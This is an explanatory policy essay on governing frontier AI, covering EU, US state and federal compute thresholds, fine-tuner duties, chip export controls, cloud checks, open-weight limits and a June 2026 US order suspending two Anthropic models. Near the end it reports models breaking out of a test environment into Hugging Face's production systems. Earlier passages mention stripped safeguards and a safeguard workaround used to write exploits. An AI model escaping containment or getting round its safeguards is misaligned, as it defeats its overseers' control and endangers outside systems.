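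Enforcement of the EU AI Act started small, with a 36-person unit to evaluate models (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). By late November, the Commission was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents, according to Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*.

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act set the threshold ten times higher, at 10²⁶ FLOP (Sexton, *What Are Frontier AI Models?*, 2026). SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers to publish safety frameworks, protect whistleblowers and report critical incidents within 15 days. The RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) reports that developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue will have to publish frameworks and report incidents within 72 hours. Illinois's SB 315 also takes effect at the start of 2027. From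 2028 it will require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, which no other state does, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

### What a fine-tuner owes

A company like Harvey changes a model's weights and sells the result under its own name, so it could look like a provider. Under a rule of thumb in the Commission's guidelines, a company that modifies someone else's model becomes a provider if the modification takes more than a third of the compute used for the original training.

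Suppose a company fine-tunes Motif 3 on a billion tokens:

fine-tune: 6 × (13.2 × 10⁹) × (1 × 10⁹) ≈ 8 × 10¹⁹ FLOP

one third of Motif's pretraining: (9.9 × 10²³) ÷ 3 = 3.3 × 10²³ FLOP

The fine-tune falls short of the threshold by a factor of about 4,000. Both runs use the same number of active parameters, so the test effectively compares token counts. The company would have to train on more than 4 trillion tokens to become a provider.

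Harvey's much larger job probably also used too little compute to make Harvey a provider. At 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second per chip, its 216,000 chip-hours come to about 3 × 10²³ FLOP. Kimi K3 has 104 billion active parameters, so its training would pass 10²⁵ FLOP after 16 trillion tokens, and Marin planned to use more tokens than that for a smaller model. If K3's training did exceed 10²⁵ FLOP, Harvey used less than a tenth of the compute that would make it a provider.

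Cursor may be the exception, if its post-training for Composer 2.5 really took more than five times as much compute as Moonshot's original training. The Commission expected few modifications to meet the test in 2025 but more to do so later, which could happen through heavy reinforcement learning. A modifier that becomes a provider has to document only its own changes and data, unless the original model posed systemic risk, in which case it also takes on the duties for systemic risk.

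If a modifier can't find out or estimate the original compute, the guidelines set the limit at a third of 10²⁵ FLOP for a model with systemic risk and a third of 10²³ FLOP for any other. A developer's secrecy can therefore leave its customers with a lower limit. If Motif had published nothing about its training, the limit for modifying Motif 3 would be ten times lower.

Compute is a poor measure of how much more dangerous a modification makes a model. Stripping the safeguards from GLM-5.3 probably takes far less training than teaching a model law. Under the Commission's guidelines, the one-third test is only indicative, and the underlying question is whether a model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk changed significantly. The Commission could apply that standard to a company that openly sold a stripped model. A lower threshold wouldn't make a criminal who strips a model at home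 notify anyone, and it would mostly add paperwork for companies like Harvey.

### What a cheap new builder owes

Marin's run, at about 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, is a quarter of the EU's upper threshold and a fortieth of the threshold in California and New York. At Magic's cost per operation, a run of that size would cost about $6 million, a run of 10²⁵ FLOP about $25 million, and a run of 10²⁶ FLOP about $245 million. A well-funded start-up could therefore afford to reach the EU threshold, while the California and New York threshold mostly concerns large companies.

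In Europe, a commercial developer with a model of Marin's size has only the basic duties. If it releases the weights under a genuinely free licence and doesn't charge for them, it doesn't have to provide the documentation or appoint a European representative, but it must still have a copyright policy and provide a summary of its training data. Kimi K3 wouldn't qualify for this exemption even if it posed no systemic risk, because Moonshot requires large hosts to sign a separate agreement, and the guidelines disqualify models with separate commercial licences.

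Magic estimates that DeepSeek V4 Pro's pretraining used 9.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP, just under the European threshold. The Act counts all training compute, so even modest post-training would put the model over the threshold.

Better methods also make any fixed compute threshold less effective. If they halve the compute needed every eight months, a developer can match today's 10²⁵ FLOP model with 10²⁴ FLOP after about 27 months. Meanwhile, the leaders' models keep growing, so more of them exceed the threshold. Sexton cites Epoch AI's count of at least 30 models above 10²⁵ FLOP by June 2025 and a projection of 357 by 2030, of which 239 would be above 10²⁶. A fixed threshold can therefore cover too many large models while missing smaller ones that are dangerous.

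Sexton proposes defining the frontier by capability and letting experts adjust the threshold. The EU partly does this already, because the Commission can designate a model below 10²⁵ FLOP as posing systemic risk if its capabilities or impact match those of the most advanced models. California and New York have no explicit equivalent. The Commission's priorities for 2026 included a review of the threshold, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026).

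The EU's definition of capability also has a weakness. Under the guidelines, "most advanced" is not a fixed level and will change as models improve. A moving standard suits dangers that come from being ahead of everyone else, but a model that can break into a browser does not become less dangerous when newer models get better at it. By 2028, a cheap model as good at hacking as GLM-5.3 might be too far behind the frontier to count as "most advanced". For dangers like this, a fixed test of what the model can do would work better than either compute or rank.

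### Chips and rented computing

Chip controls reach builders who may ignore another country's AI law. The United States restricted sales of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China in October 2022, and later extended the restrictions to countries that might pass chips on. In January 2025 the Biden administration added a framework that sorted countries into three tiers. According to Woodward and Rogoyski, eighteen close allies got preferential access, arms-embargoed countries got almost none, and all other countries faced caps. The framework also put the weights of closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP under export control for the first time. The Trump administration rescinded the framework in May 2025, before its main obligations took effect, but left the underlying legal powers in place.

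The effect of a chip shortage depends on what the buyer wants to do. Running K3 takes eight B300s, while Motif trained on 768 B200s, and Cursor and SpaceX were using more than 100,000 chips for their joint model. A smuggler who gets a thousand chips across a border could supply more than a hundred small operators or one training run the size of Motif's, but only about 1% of the Cursor and SpaceX cluster. Export controls that let some chips through therefore barely affect operators, but they still hold back anyone trying to build a leading model, mainly by limiting experiments.

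Just Security argues that controls may delay followers but can no longer determine who leads, because open weights, fine-tuning and developer networks have spread innovation around the world. This is convincing for fine-tuning and for the use of AI, but less so for frontier training, where followers can read the same papers but lack the leaders' computing power. A delay of a few months is also worth having if somebody uses it to fix vulnerabilities.

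A builder can also rent chips, as Abu Dhabi's Technology Innovation Institute did for Falcon 180B. Export controls on physical shipments don't cover a customer who logs in from abroad. Customer checks would fill this gap by requiring cloud companies to verify who their customers are, as banks do, and to report unusually large training jobs. The US Commerce Department proposed such rules in January 2024. In *Distributed and Decentralised Training*, Kryś, Sharma and Egan (2025) judged that work on customer checks and workload monitoring was moving too slowly.

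Their main worry is "compute structuring", in which a developer divides a training run among cloud companies, much as someone might split a large bank deposit to avoid a report. A run of 10²⁶ FLOP would take about 32,000 chips for three months at the speed assumed above. If the developer divided it evenly among ten cloud companies, each would host a 3,200-chip job that doesn't look like a frontier run. The developer's legal duties would stay the same, because the thresholds count the total, but no single cloud company could see that total unless the companies shared information.

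### Training in many places at once

Splitting a training run across sites used to be impractical because the chips had to exchange results constantly over very fast connections. Kryś and colleagues describe methods that often cut this communication by as much as a factor of 500. Each site trains a full copy of the model on different text, and the sites combine their changes only occasionally.

Kryś and colleagues separate two uses of these methods. In distributed training, one organisation coordinates several data centres, usually because no single site has enough power. OpenAI did this for GPT-4.5 and Google for Gemini 1.5. Because one organisation is in charge, regulators still know whom to contact. In decentralised training, many volunteers or small companies contribute chips over the internet. The eventual aim is to have no coordinator, which would leave nobody able to order the run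 to stop. By July 2025, start-ups had trained models of about 10 billion parameters this way, using chips on different continents, but these did worse on tests than ordinary models of the same size.

One of these models, INTELLECT-1, combined its copies only once every 38 minutes. Sending 10 billion numbers of one byte each in that time takes a connection of about 35 megabits a second, which many homes have. For a model the size of K3, the same schedule takes nearly 10 gigabits a second. Memory is the larger obstacle, since each site needs a full copy of the model in training, which for K3 takes about twenty B300 machines. Volunteers with gaming computers can't train a model of that size with present methods, but a dozen medium-sized data centres could.

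So distributed training weakens rules that depend on spotting one enormous site much more than it weakens controls on the total supply of chips. Kryś and colleagues also consider export controls still relevant, and they expect large companies to stay ahead because those companies can adopt any useful method themselves. They suggest future controls might also cover the networking equipment inside machines and the speed of chips' memory.

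### Limits on publishing weights

A government could forbid developers to publish some weights, require a licence to publish them, or make developers first prove that a model is safe enough. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) takes the last approach, proposing tiers of openness based on a risk assessment of each model. Z.AI voluntarily did something similar when it held back GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks.

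All these limits have to apply before release. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, argues that export controls can still work, but only at the right chokepoints. Even *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*, NVIDIA's July 2026 open letter defending open weights, concedes that developers lose control of what they publish. The letter praises open models for lowering costs and freeing customers from dependence on one supplier, but accepts that they carry "real and distinct risks".

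NVIDIA organised the letter after talk that the Trump administration might restrict open models. OpenAI and Google signed a few days late. Anthropic had not signed by 29 July, when Masnick (2026) accused it of opposing a ban in name only in *Anthropic Says It's Against A Ban On Open Weight Models*. Most of the signatories have something to gain. NVIDIA, for example, sells chips to companies that run open models. Anthropic has never published a model's weights and competes with companies that do.

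Encryption is the usual precedent. In the 1990s the United States treated strong encryption as a munition and restricted its export. Woodward and Rogoyski recall that the knowledge spread through papers and free software, and that the government had largely dismantled the controls by 2000. The comparison holds for weights that are already public, but it is weaker for a model still on its developer's machines, because a competent programmer could write encryption software from a published paper, while nobody can reproduce K3 from Moonshot's report.

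A ban by one country would achieve little at present. The best open-weight model is Chinese, so attackers would still have had it if the United States had forbidden its own developers to publish. Forbidding Americans to use Chinese models would hurt Harvey and other lawful companies, while criminals would ignore the ban. Hedlin (2026) starts from the same facts but argues in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* that the United States should make safer open models a national priority. Safer American models would help companies that want them, but attackers could still choose less safe ones.

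An American licensing system would also face a constitutional challenge. *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* (Vagle, 2026) considers it unclear whether weights are speech, but still recommends building First Amendment protections into any licensing system.

A limit that both the United States and China accepted would be much stronger, because nearly all the leading open models come from those two countries. It would also make everyone else more dependent on them. *A Closing Door on Open Weights?*, published in October by the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, examines what reduced access to open weights would mean for national independence in AI. China could also act alone. Woodward and Rogoyski note that it might restrict future models if, for example, somebody used a Chinese model to attack Chinese interests.

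### Nineteen days without Fable 5

A government can also control who uses a model whose weights stay private. The United States tried this in June 2026 with Anthropic's two most advanced models: Fable 5, which anyone could use, and the more specialised Mythos 5.

At 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on 12 June, Anthropic received an "is-informed" letter from the Commerce Department, which tells a company that specified exports now need a licence. This one covered any transfer of the two models to any foreign person anywhere, including those in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic couldn't separate foreign users from Americans at short notice, so it switched off both models for everyone the same day. Its other models stayed available. Woodward and Rogoyski report that businesses that had built the models into their work stopped mid-task.

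The government did not publish its reasons. According to Woodward and Rogoyski, reports pointed to a way around Fable 5's safeguards that let users find unknown vulnerabilities and write working exploits. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says the demonstration found only a few minor, known vulnerabilities, which other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find without a workaround. Anthropic had an obvious interest in playing down the problem, and outsiders could not check either account.

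On 26 June, a further letter allowed certain trusted partners and Anthropic's foreign employees to use Mythos 5, which was otherwise available only to approved American institutions. On 1 July, nineteen days after the first letter, Anthropic restored Fable 5 internationally with tighter safeguards.

The order stopped people using a model faster than any other instrument considered here. Within hours it cut off every customer of two leading models, in Paris and California alike, because the only way to exclude some users was to exclude all of them. Companies have had to prepare for another such order. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advises developers and their customers to consider whether they need controls on users' nationality. Even with such controls, a foreign spy could borrow an American's account.

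The order could not restrict anyone who ran a model on their own chips. On 16 July, two weeks after Fable 5 returned, Moonshot announced K3, and anyone could soon download it. The main limit on controlling access is that it delays a capability's spread only until a builder publishes a model good enough for the same purpose.

Using the power may also weaken it. Woodward and Rogoyski compare AI with satellite navigation, where Europe, Russia and China spent tens of billions of dollars on their own systems because the United States might deny them its GPS signal. After the order, the French president warned that European governments could not build on models that someone might switch off overnight. Few of them can build a replacement for Fable 5, but they can download open weights. As more of them do, the next order will reach fewer users.

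Lawyers noted that the United States had never before enforced export controls against access to a running model, and that foreigners' remote use of American software had not generally counted as an export. Anthropic did not dispute that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but it wanted a statutory process that was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". An executive order the same month set up a standing government review of frontier models before release, but Congress had not written such a process into law by December.

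### The bills before Congress

Three proposals in Congress would each create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). None would override stronger state laws.

The proposals differ in how far they go. Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act comes closest to a licence, since it would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable when a model's unintended actions harm third parties. It would also let the government limit how fast capabilities grow, though most of its measures would take 18 months to start.

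All three bills are aimed at builders. Requiring approval before release would let the government intervene before American weights are public, and evaluators inside a company could see models that staff use before the public does, as Anthropic's staff did with Mythos Preview. None of the bills would let the US government stop Z.AI from publishing models in Beijing. Eighteen months is also a long time, since open-weight models are only three to seven months behind the leading models. Any of the bills would still need President Trump's signature.

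### Where to put the oversight

Supporters of oversight at the builders can point to how few there are to oversee. Only a handful of companies lead, their data centres are visible from space, and operators can spread only what builders release. A regulator with 36 evaluators can follow ten developers but not ten thousand fine-tuners. This approach is weaker for small models, because a $15 million model falls below every threshold that triggers safety duties. That seems tolerable for now, since such a model rarely offers a dangerous capability that larger open models lack. It will become less tolerable as methods improve, which is a reason to test small models' hacking and biology skills directly instead of exempting them on compute alone.

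Others would regulate companies instead of models. Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan argued for this in a 2025 paper for the Carnegie Endowment, and suggested that spending on AI research could determine which companies the rules cover. This fits how the leading developers work, because most of their computing goes to experiments, which a threshold applied to one finished model doesn't count. Rules on a company can also cover its security, its internal use of models and its treatment of whistleblowers. New York's revenue test is already a step in this direction. But a spending or revenue test would miss a small builder that publishes a dangerous model, so it works better alongside a test of capabilities than as a replacement for one.

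Woodward and Rogoyski make the best case for rules on deployment. In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke out of what the company believed was an isolated test environment and reached Hugging Face's production systems. OpenAI had reduced the models' safeguards for the test. Woodward and Rogoyski blame the breach more on the failure to contain the models than on their abilities, and point out that any organisation can practise containment without owning a frontier model. Sexton adds that rules on models don't cover the agent software built around them, and that people should answer for what they do with AI. Rules on deployment suit ordinary companies and accidents well.

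Hosts are a promising target for rules against deliberate misuse. Most people who use a model as large as K3 will rent it from a host, which can watch for attacks and close accounts much as Anthropic can. An attacker can avoid a watchful host by renting bare chips, so rules for hosts need to be backed by checks on customers who rent chips. Neither measure helps with models small enough to run on a personal computer, and those models are becoming able to do harder tasks.

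The remaining position is that capabilities will spread whatever governments do, so governments should focus on defences. Kryś and colleagues call for more research on how society can withstand widely available AI, and *Beyond the Binary* pairs its release tiers with investment in preparedness. Hacking capabilities have already spread, and patching software protects against every attacker, whichever model they use. But defences take time to build. Anthropic's partners had months to use Mythos Preview before attackers had GLM-5.3, but many small organisations run old systems and can't patch that quickly. Biological defences such as vaccines and better ventilation take years. Controls on builders and on publication give defenders some of that time, so someone who thinks spread is inevitable still has reason to want to delay it.

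### The instruments and the five tasks

The table shows how each instrument affects an actor attempting each task. "Clouds" refers to customer checks by companies that rent out chips, and "access orders" refers to measures like the one from June 2026.

| Instrument | Using a service | Running weights | Fine-tuning | Training from scratch | Staying at the frontier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU duties from 10²³ FLOP | None | None | Only above a third of the original compute | Basic duties, fewer for free models | Basic duties |
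| EU duties from 10²⁵ FLOP | None | None | Only above a third of the original compute | Cheap builders escape unless designated | Full safety duties |
| California and New York, from 10²⁶ FLOP | None | None | Very unlikely to apply | Cheap builders escape | Frameworks and incident reports |
| Chip export controls | None | Slight | Slight | Raise cost and delay | Strongest effect, through experiments |
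| Clouds | None | Only on rented chips | Only on rented chips | Useful unless the run is split | Little, since the leaders are known |
| Limits on publishing weights | None | Future models only | Future models only | Apply if the builder wants to publish | Apply if the builder wants to publish |
| Access orders | Immediate and complete | None | Only through the provider's service | Can remove a teacher for distillation | Can cost a leader its customers |
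| Bills in Congress | Could keep a model off the market | Could prevent an American release | Could prevent an American release | Depends on the final definitions | Evaluation, and approval under one bill |
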